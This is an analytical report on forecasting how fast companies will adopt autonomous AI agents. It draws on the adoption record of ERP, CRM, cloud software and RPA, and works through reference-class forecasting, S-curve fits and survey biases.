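# Forecasting enterprise adoption of autonomous AI agents from past IT rollouts

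## What is being forecast, and how can past rollouts help?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using other software, with little or no human direction. Vendors now sell agents to companies for work such as answering customers, handling insurance claims and paying bills, and analysts, consultants and AI developers publish forecasts of how soon companies will rely on them. Since the 1990s, companies have also installed shared software for finance and inventory, customer databases, programs rented over the internet, and scripts that imitate a clerk at a keyboard. Those rollouts left a record of how long adoption took, how often projects failed and how much they cost. Anyone can check a forecast about agents against that record, as long as both concern the same kind of event.

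Forecasts that sound alike often concern different events. In a June press release, Gartner (2025), a firm that advises companies on technology, predicted that by 2028, 33% of business software applications would include "agentic AI", up from less than 1% in 2024. It also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions on their own, up from 0%. An article on the firm's website, *Intelligent Agents in AI Really Can Work Alone. Here's How*, combines the two predictions in one sentence, as if including agents in software would lead to agents making those decisions.

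The share of a company's software that contains agents can differ widely from the share of its decisions that agents make. Suppose a company has 200 applications, 66 of which contain an agent, and staff approve everything the agents propose. Agents are then in 33% of its software but make none of its decisions. A rival with 200 applications might have a single agent that settles 1,500 of every 10,000 decisions the company makes. Agents are then in only 0.5% of its software but make 15% of its decisions. Vendors could also reach the 33% by themselves, by adding agents to products their customers already own, whereas the 15% depends on what customers allow. It is also far from clear how anyone would count day-to-day work decisions.

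In August 2025, Gartner (2025) again forecast rapid adoption, predicting that 40% of business applications would have "task-specific" agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. The June forecast was 33% by 2028. The change could mean that Gartner expected adoption two years sooner than it had two months earlier, but it could equally reflect a looser definition of an agent. The wording does not make clear which, and none of the three forecasts has yet reached its target date.

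AI forecasts in general have the same problem. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed predictions of AI that can do most economically valuable work. They concluded that much of the apparent disagreement arises because some forecasts are about what the technology can do, others about where organizations have deployed it, and others about how far society has changed. They cite a large survey of experts whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, the median was 2116, 69 years later. But Sarma and colleagues also found people who reached very different conclusions from the same definitions and data.

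### What counts as adoption

Researchers have not settled on a definition of an agent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using four tests for inclusion instead of proposing their own definition. A product had to do most of a task independently and pursue a broadly stated goal, in practice by making at least three calls to other software without step-by-step instructions. It also had to be able to change things in the systems it reached, not only converse with a user, and adapt to new tasks. They also left out products confined to one field. That restriction would exclude too much from a forecast of business adoption, since a finance department might buy an agent that only pays invoices.

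An AI assistant answers or drafts when a person asks and then waits, while an agent goes on to carry out the task. Product labels don't reliably show which is which. In its June 2025 release, Gartner complained of "agent washing", in which vendors rename assistants, chatbots and older automation as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors actually sold agents. Surveys that ask companies whether they use agents will therefore count many chatbots.

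The most important forecasts here are about consequential business functions, meaning work in which a wrong decision costs serious money, harms someone or breaks the law. Payments, credit, claims, hiring, procurement and changes to live computer systems qualify, but summarizing a meeting normally does not. Companies could adopt agents almost everywhere for harmless work and hardly at all for consequential work, and a single adoption figure would mix the two.

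Adoption also has stages: purchase, pilot, regular use, and decisions without human approval of each case. For example, a manufacturer might sign a contract for an agent that pays supplier invoices, or find that its accounting software now includes one. It has then bought the agent, but its payments still go out exactly as before. In the pilot, the agent handles the invoices of twenty suppliers for three months. It reads each invoice, finds the purchase order and delivery record, checks that quantities and prices agree, and proposes a payment. Meanwhile, clerks process the same invoices the old way and compare the results.

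If the comparison satisfies the finance director, the agent goes into regular use for all suppliers. It does the searching and typing, but a clerk still decides whether to approve each proposed payment before any money moves. The agent decides without approval only when the company lets it release money by itself. The company would probably set limits, such as known suppliers, unchanged bank details and sums below $5,000, and ask staff to review the exceptions and a sample of past payments. Even so, if a fraudulent invoice passes the checks, the company will pay it before anyone has seen it. A company may keep the clerk's approval permanently, or remove it and then restore it after a bad error.

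Researchers who study business technology have long divided adoption in a similar way, because a purchase alone changes little. Swanson's *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated* reviews several such schemes. One runs from awareness and interest through trial and commitment to limited and then general deployment. Another continues past deployment to "routinization", when use of the system has become routine, and "infusion", when the system has become part of how the company operates and manages itself. None of the schemes has a step at which decisions stop passing through a person, so the older research offers the least help with agents that decide alone.

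Product descriptions do not fill that gap. Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's remaining role, which can be operator (level 1), collaborator (2), consultant (3), approver (4) or observer (5). A clerk who signs off each invoice is an approver, and becomes an observer once the sign-off is removed. The project's website, the AI Agent Index (2025), places enterprise agents at levels 3 to 5 after deployment, which includes both roles. But the ratings describe the most capable version a customer could readily set up, so they do not show what customers have switched on. Gartner (2026) has since predicted that agents will first disrupt work that involves many approvals, with authority passing to "policy-bound agents" while people supervise outcomes. That forecast is about decisions made without approval, so counts of purchases or pilots could not confirm it.

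Even for that stage, a forecaster has to choose a unit. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 invoices fall below the $5,000 limit but make up only 30% of the money. The agent decides 80% of the invoices but 30% of the spending, in one function of one company. To be testable, a forecast has to name the companies, the function, the stage, the share and the date. An example, with purely illustrative numbers, is that by the end of 2028 a tenth of large US companies will let an agent release at least half of their supplier payments without a person approving each one.

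### The earlier systems

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software keeps a company's finance, purchasing, stock, production and staff records in one shared system. When a warehouse books in a delivery, purchasing and accounts see the same entry, and the invoice agent described above would look up its purchase orders there. To set this up, a company has to merge its departments' separate files, agree on one list of suppliers and products, and either change its procedures to fit the software or pay to change the software. Swanson cites research in which staff had to learn the revised processes before they could use ERP effectively, and in which business performance often dipped when the system was first introduced.

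Customer relationship management (CRM) software records and manages dealings with customers, including who they are, what they bought, which offers are open and what they complained about. Much of the change involved in adopting it is a change of habits. The records are only as good as what salespeople type in, and people who kept their contacts in a private notebook now have to share them with colleagues and managers. Sales, marketing and service departments must also agree on what counts as a customer and who may change a customer's record.

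Robotic process automation (RPA) uses scripts that follow fixed rules to click and type through existing programs. For example, a script can open an emailed invoice with a standard layout, copy the amount into the accounting screen and press save. The existing programs don't have to change, but somebody has to write out the exact procedure, decide who handles cases the rules don't cover, and repair the script when a screen or form changes. RPA is the older system most similar to an AI agent, but a person specifies every step of an RPA script in advance.

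### The inside view and the outside view

The reason to consult such a record comes from the psychology of planning. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the standard example, a mistake of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down how long it would take to submit a finished draft, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

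Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, a specialist in curriculum development on the team, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox, whose own estimate had been as hopeful as the rest, realized that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Fox thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took another eight years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

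To estimate from the plan, the chapters already written and the skills in the room is to take the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. Fox's second answer took the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases. Those similar cases are the reference class, and the base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in that class: here, failure in 40% of cases, and seven to ten years for the rest. (Kahneman credits the two terms to himself and his colleague Amos Tversky; in an interview, McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Dan Lovallo recalls coining them with Kahneman in about 1993.)

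Kahneman admits that the story is weak evidence. It rests on one man's memory of a few teams rather than a survey, and he calls the close match with the actual eight years a fluke. He claims only that, if the reference class is well chosen, the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies and may show that the inside estimate is far off.

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explain that detailed knowledge of a project can mislead because each possible mishap is unlikely, yet the chance of at least one may be large. A building, for example, opens on time only if deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If an agent rollout has to clear ten independent hurdles, such as clean supplier data, a working link to the bank and the auditors' consent, and each has a 90% chance of going smoothly, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A planner who looks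 at the hurdles one by one sees nothing to worry about, but a record of finished projects already includes the effect of all of them, even those nobody would have thought to list.

### Reference-class forecasting, step by step

Kahneman and Tversky turned this into a procedure, published in 1979. Lovallo and Kahneman restated it for managers in *Delusions of Success* (2003), and Flyvbjerg adapted it for construction in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006).

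The forecaster first chooses a reference class, which must be broad enough to yield statistics and narrow enough to resemble the case. *The outside view*, an online chapter on forecasting, quotes Lovallo and Kahneman's example of a manager planning a chemical plant that will use a new process. Plants that make other chemicals by processes that were new at the time may be a better guide than existing plants that make the same chemical, because the novelty of the process may matter more than the product. By the same reasoning, agents may belong with earlier kinds of business automation rather than with other AI products, though which class suits them is in dispute. Kahneman and Tversky add that changing the unit can make unlike cases comparable. For example, a forecaster can compare development projects with very different costs by the percentage each went over budget.

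Then the forecaster obtains the distribution of outcomes in the class, including the average, the extremes and any clusters. The distribution must include failures. If Fox had recalled only finished textbooks, he would have estimated seven to ten years and missed the 40% chance that the textbook would never be finished.

Next comes the placing of the case within that distribution, and here intuition goes wrong in a particular way. Kahneman and Tversky describe an editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of its kind and so expects its sales to be in the top 5%. That would be right only if impressions predicted sales perfectly. If they predicted nothing, the best guess for every book would be average sales. In between, the estimate should move toward the average, and the poorer the editor's record, the further it should move. Hence the correction:

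forecast = class average + r × (inside estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between earlier inside estimates and the actual outcomes, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Suppose a company plans to have its invoice agent in regular use within 12 months, similar projects took 24 months on average, and r is 0.3. The forecast is 24 + 0.3 × (12 − 24), or 20.4 months. If r were 0.6, it would be 16.8 months. If some projects in the class never finished, these forecasts apply only if this one does finish, and the chance of abandonment needs its own base rate.

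Few companies keep the records needed to calculate r. Kahneman and Tversky suggest instead asking how often the expert would correctly predict which of two cases will turn out higher. Doubling that proportion and subtracting 1 gives a rough r, so an expert who is right about 80% of pairs gets 0.6. In their example, the editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, but such books average 4,000. With an r of 0.6, the corrected forecast is 8,800.

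The weight r is easy to apply backwards. In the 2003 article, as quoted in *The outside view*, a film executive expects sales of $95 million, similar films average $40 million and r is 0.6. The formula gives $73 million, but the article gives $62 million because it starts from the executive's estimate and moves 60% of the way to the average. By that method, a forecaster whose predictions were perfect (r = 1) would have to discard his own forecast and use the average. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) applies the weight correctly to a rail line with an intuitive cost estimate of $4 billion, a class average of $7 billion and an r of 0.6, and gets $5.2 billion.

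A more serious limit of the formula is that correlation measures whether estimates rise and fall with outcomes, not whether they are right on average. If planners always estimated half the true time, r would be 1 and the formula would leave their 12-month estimate unchanged. Flyvbjerg's adaptation addresses this by using past overruns directly. He finds the class of comparable projects, establishes its distribution, and compares the new project with it. He then raises the estimate by the margin past projects needed, to offset optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate cost and time. The method was first used in practice in 2004, on a tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million plus a 25% allowance. Using evidence from 46 comparable rail projects, reviewers estimated that the project needed a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within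 it, or £400 million for an 80% chance.

A forecast also needs a range, and people make their ranges too narrow. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky summarize, the true value typically fell outside people's 98% ranges more than 25% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. They recommend multiplying the width of the range for the whole class by √(1 − r²). If 90% of past projects took between 10 and 38 months, a width of 28, then an r of 0.3 reduces it only to about 26.7. The invoice project's forecast of 20.4 months therefore has a range of roughly 7 to 34. The calculation assumes a symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution, which project durations seldom have, but it shows well enough that weak knowledge of the particular case hardly narrows the range.

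In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had tested the method systematically. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 papers in *Reference class forecasting* and found that it usually beats conventional estimates, with exceptions. One of the reviewed studies found an advantage only where the past projects closely resembled the new one. Another, of 57 hydropower dams, found that the method would have stopped some bad projects and also some good ones, with no overall gain. Some critics attribute overruns more to complexity and honest error than to bias. The cause matters for preventing overruns, but the statistical correction can help whatever the cause, provided that the new project resembles the old ones.

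That proviso is hard to meet for agents. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes and that a good reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky answer the general objection by pointing out that fallible forecasters who try to predict rare exceptions will also predict many that never occur. Their answer is strong for a company planning one rollout, because it can draw on many earlier ERP, CRM and RPA projects. It is weaker for a forecast of how fast agents will spread through the whole economy, because each earlier technology then counts as one case, and ERP, CRM, cloud software and RPA provide only four.

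## How long did ERP, CRM and cloud software take to spread?

Companies have been installing ERP since the 1990s, but in 2023 only 43.3% of EU firms with ten or more staff used it, up 5.4 percentage points from 2021, according to Eurostat's *E-business integration* (2024). Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, takes its figures from national surveys that share a model questionnaire. In 2023 they covered 150,400 of the EU's 1.47 million firms of that size, which makes them much more reliable than a vendor's poll of its customers. But the surveys leave out banks and insurers, so they miss much of the credit and claims work where agents' mistakes would be costly.

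The table shows the share of EU firms that used or bought each kind of software in selected years. "About" marks estimates worked out from other published figures.

| Year | ERP | CRM | CRM for marketing analysis | Any paid cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21% | 24% | 17% | |
| 2012 | 22% | 26% | 19% | |
| 2014 | | | | 17.8% |
| 2016 | | | | about 21% |
| 2018 | | | | 26.2% |
| 2019 | 36% | | | |
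| 2021 | 37.9% | | 19.5% | about 41% |
| 2023 | 43.3% | 25.8% (new question) | | 45.3% |
| 2025 | about 46% | about 29% | | 52.7% |

The 2010 and 2012 figures come from *Enterprises making slow progress in adopting ICT for e-business integration* (Giannakouris and Smihily, 2013). The 2019 ERP figure comes from the European Commission's *Digital Economy and Society Index 2022* (2022). A few countries have earlier records. For example, the Czech statistical office, ČSÚ, found that 19% of Czech firms used ERP in January 2007.

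Eurostat's *Larger enterprises used more e-business apps in 2025* reports that 41% of small firms (10 to 49 staff) and 89% of large ones (250 or more) used ERP in 2025, but it gives no total for ERP alone. Small firms make up about 83% of all firms in the survey, medium firms 14% and large firms 3%. Those weights imply that about 66% of medium firms used ERP in 2023. If that share rose by a few points by 2025, about 46% of all firms used ERP that year.

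### Where the series break

Eurostat (2025) notes that it asks some survey questions only every two or three years, and that improving a question usually makes its results no longer comparable with earlier ones. The EU's membership has also changed. The ERP totals for 2010 and 2012 include Britain, where only 9% of firms reported using ERP in 2012, but the later totals do not. If Britain had an eighth of the firms, excluding it would raise the 2012 figure from 22% to about 24%, which accounts for only a small part of the rise to 36% by 2019.

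A bigger worry is that firms may have interpreted the question differently. Between 2010 and 2012, reported ERP use fell from 29% to 24% in Germany and from 40% to 33% in Belgium, while in France it rose from 24% to 33%. So many German and Belgian companies are unlikely to have removed their ERP systems in two years. Giannakouris and Smihily warn that firms may understand the term differently because ERP packages vary from country to country. Some of the growth after 2012 could therefore come from more firms calling their software ERP. Ireland's figures are a useful check on the EU trend because changes in EU membership don't affect them. Ireland's share was 20% in 2010 and, according to the country's statistical office, the CSO, 34.7% in 2025, a slower rise than in the EU as a whole.

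Eurostat changed its CRM question in 2023 and says that the results are not comparable with earlier ones. The earlier surveys asked separately about two uses of CRM: storing customer information for the rest of the company, which is the CRM column in the table up to 2012, and analyzing that information for marketing. In 2021, according to the European Commission, 34% of small and medium firms and 65% of large ones had CRM, or about 35% of all firms. The figure for all firms was 25.8% in 2023, but given the changed question, this does not necessarily mean that a quarter of the users had given CRM up.

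Data on CRM for marketing analysis cover a longer period and show little change. Trading Economics' *Enterprises Using Software Solutions, Like CRM To Analyse Information About Clients*, a copy of Eurostat's series, has a low of 17.0% in 2009, a high of 21.1% in 2017 and 19.5% in 2021. This software is useful and widely sold, but its use levelled off at about a fifth of firms, perhaps because most firms that wanted such analysis already had it, or because others did the same work in different programs.

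### From two figures to a speed

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve. A few firms start, more join as the product improves and they see it working elsewhere, and growth slows once most of the firms that want it have it. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

share = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here t is the year, t0 is the year the share reaches 50%, and k is the growth rate, which sets how steep the curve is. To find k, a forecaster converts each share into ln(share / (1 − share)), the logarithm of the odds that a firm has adopted. On a logistic curve, this number rises by k every year. It is −2.197 at 10% and +2.197 at 90%, a difference of 4.39, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 / k years.

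For ERP, the 2021 share of 37.9% gives log-odds of ln(0.379 / 0.621) = −0.494, and the 2023 share of 43.3% gives ln(0.433 / 0.567) = −0.270. The log-odds rise by 0.224 in two years, so k is about 0.11 per year and going from 10% to 90% takes about 39 years. On this curve, ERP passed 10% in about 2006, reached half of all firms in 2025 and will reach 90% in about 2045.

A curve with two unknowns can be fitted to any two points, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. The curve does poorly on other years. It gives 15% for 2010, when the surveyed share was 21%, and 49% for 2025, which is probably too high. For the total to reach 49%, about 87% of medium firms would have had to use ERP in 2025, up from 66% in 2023 and almost level with the 89% of large firms that used it. More probably, k fell to about 0.06 after 2023. It was only about 0.04 between 2019 and 2021, so adoption seems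 to have been unusually fast in the two years used for the calculation.

A longer interval smooths out such swings. From 2019 to 2023, k averages 0.08, a rate at which adoption would take 57 years to rise from 10% to 90%. From 2012 to 2023 it averages 0.09, or about 48 years, though that interval includes the change in membership. The 39-year figure is therefore probably too short for ERP, if adoption is approaching 100% at all.

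The assumption that every firm will eventually adopt ERP is the weakest part of the calculation. Company websites are cheaper and simpler than ERP, and in 2012, when 71% of firms had one, Giannakouris and Smihily expected further growth. The share was 77.8% in 2021 and 78.1% in 2023, so websites may have stopped spreading with about a fifth of firms still without one. If the ceiling for ERP is 60%, dividing each share by 0.6 before taking the logarithm gives a k of 0.21, and the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes only 21 years. The same two surveys therefore fit either a slow spread to every firm or a faster spread that is mostly over.

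A single adoption curve does not fit every country. In Denmark, ERP use rose from 33% in 2012 to 67.3% in 2023. Over the same period, it rose only from 20% to 22.6% in Romania and from 20% to 21.7% in Bulgaria, which looks more like a low ceiling than an early stage of the Danish curve. Assuming a ceiling of 100% gives an absurd result for CRM use in marketing analysis, because at the average pace from 2009 to 2021, the rise from 10% to 90% would take more than 300 years.

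### Imitation and other reasons to adopt

The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, separates two reasons for adopting a product. In any year, the chance that a firm without the product will adopt it is

p + q × share

The parameter p stands for influences that don't depend on how many others have adopted, such as advertising or a new law, and q stands for imitation, which grows stronger as the product spreads. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve with k equal to q. If q is zero, adoption slows from the start, so the curve has no S-shape.

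The Bass model is more realistic than the logistic curve, but it needs more data. Between 2021 and 2023, about 4.4% of the firms without ERP adopted it each year. Pure imitation (p = 0, q = 0.11) and no imitation (p = 0.044, q = 0) both fit that rate, but ERP reaches 90% of firms in about 2045 in the first case and about 2061 in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires data from the early years, when there were few adopters to imitate, and the EU totals begin when 21% of firms already had ERP. As with the logistic curve, a forecaster also has to assume or estimate a ceiling.

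### Why large firms came first

In 2012, 18% of small firms, 44% of medium firms and 68% of large firms used ERP. By 2025, small firms had reached 41% and large firms 89%, so the gap between them had narrowed only from 50 percentage points to 48. The large firms' figures give a k of about 0.10, and extending their curve backward suggests they reached 41% in about 2001, roughly 24 years before small firms did.

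Part of the reason is that small firms pay more per employee. If choosing, setting up and learning a system costs $500,000 whatever the size of the firm, that is $500 per employee in a company of 1,000 and $20,000 in a company of 25. Real costs rise with size, but not in proportion. Small firms also have less to gain, because ERP is meant to let departments share records, and there is little to share where one person does both the purchasing and the accounts.

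Attewell (1992), in *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning*, argued that lack of know-how holds back the adoption of complex technology. A firm may know about a system and still put off buying it until it has people who can install and run it. The dominant theory at the time was that innovations spread as news does, with well-connected firms hearing first and isolated ones later. But news of a payroll program can reach every company in a month, and each company still has to learn for itself how to fit the program to its own pay rules.

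Over time, other organizations lower the barriers to adoption. Attewell's study of the spread of business computing in the United States, based on surveys and fieldwork, describes how service bureaus did the computing for firms that had no computers, consultants sold expertise by the day, and manufacturers simplified the machines. As the barriers fell, adoption sped up, and firms that had first bought computing as a service brought it in-house.

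European figures are consistent with this account. The European Commission's *Integration of Digital Technology* (2019) reports that 90% of large firms had access to specialist computing skills in 2018, against 65% of small and medium ones. Giannakouris and Smihily report that 40% of the firms that recruited or tried to recruit computing specialists in 2011 had difficulty filling the posts. Neither figure shows that lack of know-how caused the delay, since a firm with no use for ERP has no reason to hire people to run it. But if know-how is the main obstacle, software that needs less of it should spread faster.

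Eurostat counts a company with 12 staff and one with 100,000 equally, so its totals mostly describe small businesses. Because of the size gap, a forecast about large companies should start from the figures for large firms.

### Did cloud software spread faster?

Cloud services are the closest thing to a test of that theory. The supplier runs the software, storage or computers, and the customer rents them over the internet, with no servers to buy or maintain and often nothing to install.

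Cloud services spread faster than ERP. The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade* reports Eurostat figures showing that 17.8% of firms paid for a cloud service in 2014 and 52.7% did in 2025. This gives a k of about 0.15, or 29 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, compared with 48 years for ERP at its 2012–2023 rate. The difference is greater among large firms. In 2018, 55.6% of them paid for a cloud service, and Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts the share at 85% in 2025. This gives a k of 0.22, or about 20 years, compared with 43 years for ERP in large firms.

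(The figure of 17.8% also appears in the European Commission's 2019 report, as the share of firms that bought more advanced cloud services in 2018, such as accounting software or database hosting. The match is a coincidence. By 2021 the share on a similar measure was 34%, but the list of services that counted had changed, so the two figures cannot give a growth rate.)

The comparison is less impressive given what the firms bought. In 2025, 85% of cloud customers used the cloud for email, and 72% each for office programs and file storage. A company that moves its email to the cloud has changed its supplier, but its departments work much as they did before. Only 30.1% of cloud customers rented ERP software and 27.9% CRM software, according to EUbusiness. As a share of all firms, that is about 16% for ERP and 15% for CRM. If about 46% of firms use ERP, roughly a third of those rent it, decades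 after companies began installing it on their own machines. Installation therefore came before rental, the reverse of the order Attewell observed, in which the service came first.

The cloud record therefore shows only that adoption was fast where renting removed most of the work, as with email. A company that rents ERP software no longer needs its own servers for it, but still has to merge its supplier lists and agree on who may approve a purchase. The surveys also measure different stages of adoption, since the cloud question is about buying and the ERP question is about having the software to share information between departments. Some of cloud's lead may therefore come from the assimilation gap, the difference between the share of firms that have acquired a technology and the share that have deployed it.

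As a rough guide for agents, a technology now at 5% of firms would take about 32 years to reach 50% at ERP's rate from 2012 to 2023, about 20 years at the cloud rate, and about 14 years at the faster cloud rate among large firms. These figures assume that all firms could eventually adopt the technology, and they count any firm that has the software, even if a person still approves everything it does.

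## Why did buying automation software run ahead of using it?

A company can buy software without ever using it, so purchases of a technology may run years ahead of its use. In *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) introduced the assimilation gap and a way to measure it. For each technology, they compared two curves showing the running totals of companies that had acquired it and companies that had deployed it. The longer buyers take to deploy the technology, the wider the gap between the curves. As Swanson notes, the gap can be defined between any two stages, so the same method could measure the lag between piloting an agent and letting it decide without approval.

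Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies buy a program each year for five years. Half of the buyers deploy it two years later, and the other half never do. At the end of the fifth year, 50% of the companies own the program but only 15% have deployed it. If sales then stop, use will level off at 25%. A forecaster who looked only at sales would think half the market had adopted the program in five years and might well expect the rest to follow.

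Fichman and Kemerer measured the gap between buying and using three technologies that companies bought for their programmers. Relational databases store information in linked tables. Fourth-generation languages let programmers state the result they want in a few lines, without spelling out every step. Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools help a team design a program and can generate some of its code. The gap was very large for CASE tools and moderate for the other two. They also devised tests of whether two gaps really differ and whether a gap is large enough to matter. Even the moderate gaps were statistically significant.

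In *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, Kemerer (1992) asked why companies bought computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools and then didn't use them. He cited a study which found that, one year after introduction, 70% of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25% were used by a single group and 5% were used widely. He argued that the first project with a new tool usually goes worse than one done the old way, because people are still learning. Managers who expected an immediate gain are disappointed and may drop the tool before it becomes useful.

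Nobody knew how long that dip lasted. Kemerer found estimates of six months, more than a year and more than two years. In one survey, more than a third of the users of one type of CASE tool claimed full proficiency within one to two months. One trade publication told its readers to expect half the normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and a gain of 30% to 50% after that. On those figures, a team would lose three months' worth of work in the first half-year and need six to ten months to make it up once the gains began. It would break even 18 to 22 months after starting, well after most teams would have faced an annual budget review.

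### Why companies buy early and deploy late

Fichman and Kemerer named two characteristics that make a large gap between buying and using a product more likely. One is increasing returns to adoption: a product becomes more valuable as more companies use it, for example because more people know how to work with it. That gives companies a reason to buy what others are buying. The other is a knowledge barrier, the burden of learning that Attewell had described in his work on business computing. Fichman and Kemerer had already argued in *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations* (1997) that this burden slows the spread of complex technologies. Companies are quick to buy a product with both characteristics but take longer to start using it.

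The gap between buying software and using it need not last. Mithani and Ravichandran (2010), in *Population Firm Interaction and the Dynamics of Assimilation Gap*, argued that it first widens, as companies copy one another's purchases, and later narrows, as know-how spreads from successful users to buyers who got stuck. They expected the gap to peak later for more complex products. But they tested this in a simulation rather than on records of real companies, so it remains a plausible explanation for why some gaps close.

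Fichman and Kemerer concluded from their results that observers should be wary of treating sales data as evidence that a technology is destined for wide use. Where a large gap between purchase and deployment is possible, they advised forecasters to record the date of deployment as well as, or instead of, the date of purchase. The same caution applies to current AI products. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, concludes that adoption is "only the beginning of deployment".

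### The RPA surveys

RPA seemed likely to avoid the fate of CASE tools, because a company can use it without first replacing its systems or merging its records. In 2016, EY's *Get ready for robots* reported that automating a simple part of a process took two to four weeks, and that most business users could automate a simple process after a day or two of training.

The fullest record of what followed is a series of surveys by the consulting firm Deloitte. *The robots are ready. Are you?* gives the results of the September 2017 survey, and *Robotic roll-outs reap results* (2018) gives those of the next survey. *Automation with intelligence* covers the May 2019 survey, and Deloitte reused that title for its 2020 and 2021–22 surveys. Except in the last column, the percentages in the table are shares of all respondents. "About" marks estimates calculated from other published figures.

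| Survey | Respondents | Had started | More than 10 robots or automations | More than 50 | More than 50, as a share of those that had started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 424 | 53% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| 2018 | 530 | 67% | | 4% | 6% |
| 2019 | 523 | 58% | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| 2020 | 441 | 73% | 36% | 13% | 18% |
| 2021–22 | 479 | about 71% | about 34% | about 8% | about 11% |

"Had started" was a broad category that in 2017 included the 30% of organizations that had only investigated RPA or built a trial with up to five robots. Another 12% were running pilots with six to ten robots, 8% had 11 to 50, and 3% had more than 50, which Deloitte treated as operating at scale.

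Having fifty robots is also an imperfect measure of scale. A small firm might automate everything worth automating with five. Deloitte describes a bank where about 150 robots do the work of at least 400 people. A competitor looks more advanced by robot count, but it needs about 500 robots for the same work because it planned less carefully. From 2019 Deloitte counted "automations" instead of robots. One robot can run several scripts in turn, so some of the rise from 4% to 8% may come from the change of unit.

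RPA does better in the column for more than ten robots, which rises from 11% to about 34% in roughly four years. That is a growth rate k of 0.3 to 0.35, or 12 to 14 years to go from 10% to 90%. Cloud services among large EU firms would take about 20 years to make the same increase at their average rate. So RPA may have reached regular use faster than the older systems did, at least among the kinds of companies Deloitte surveyed, though nearly all of the rise came before the last survey.

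### Who answered

These surveys did not follow the same companies over time. Between 2020 and 2021–22, the share of respondents from the Americas rose from 21% to 47%, while the share from Europe and Africa fell from 67% to 48%. The apparent fall in the share using automation at scale, from 13% to about 8%, more likely reflects this change than companies removing their robots. The drop in the share that had started automating, from 67% in 2018 to 58% in 2019, is equally unlikely to be real.

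Deloitte's year-to-year comparisons are also inconsistent. Its 2018 release gives the share that had started in the previous year as 49%, but the 2017 report gives 53%. The 2020 report gives the 2019 share as 48%, but the 2019 results give 58%. Both discrepancies make growth look faster. The 2020 report also states that 78% of respondents had implemented RPA, but Deloitte put that question only to the 320 who had started automating. As a share of all 441 respondents, the figure is about 57%.

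Deloitte sells advice on automation and builds and runs it for clients, so it has an interest in high figures. Its respondents were also probably keener on automation than average. In 2020, a fifth of them were heads of automation, a job that exists only in companies that already automate. They also came from big companies, and the 530 respondents in 2018 represented combined revenues of $3.5 trillion, an average of $6.6 billion each.

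About 71% of respondents to Deloitte's 2021–22 survey had started automating, but official statistics cover a very different population. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites figures showing that 7.7% of EU enterprises used AI of any kind in 2021. The share that used AI to automate processes must have been lower still, because that is only one of the uses Eurostat counts.

Part of that difference comes from definitions, because an ordinary RPA script need not contain any AI. Sampling alone can also produce a large difference. Suppose that 70% of large firms, 30% of medium firms and 5% of small firms use some technology. With the weights in Eurostat's surveys (3% large, 14% medium, 83% small), only about 10% of all firms use it. A survey of large companies would give 70%, and both figures would be correct. A forecast based on one kind of survey and checked against the other will seem to fail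 or succeed for reasons unrelated to the technology.

### What became of the forecasts

In 2017, Deloitte expected the share of organizations that had started with RPA to rise from 53% to 72% within two years, because another 19% planned to adopt it. This forecast took an inside view, relying on the companies' own plans and assuming that all of them would go ahead on time. By May 2019, four months before the two years were up, the share was 58%. It reached 73% in mid-2020, but by then the question covered automation more broadly.

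Deloitte also forecast that RPA would be nearly universal within five years if adoption continued at its current level. In 2016, 45% of respondents had at least investigated RPA, so a straight line through that figure and the 53% of 2017 would reach 93% in 2022. However, only 143 people answered in 2016, so chance alone could explain the rise of eight percentage points.

The forecast did not come true. In 2021–22, about 71% of the sample had started with some form of automation, and 74% of those were implementing RPA. That is about 53% of the whole sample, which is far from universal and no higher than the 57% in 2020. A forecaster in 2017 could have done better by asking how many companies that start with a technology go on to use it heavily, although the answer depends a great deal on what counts as starting.

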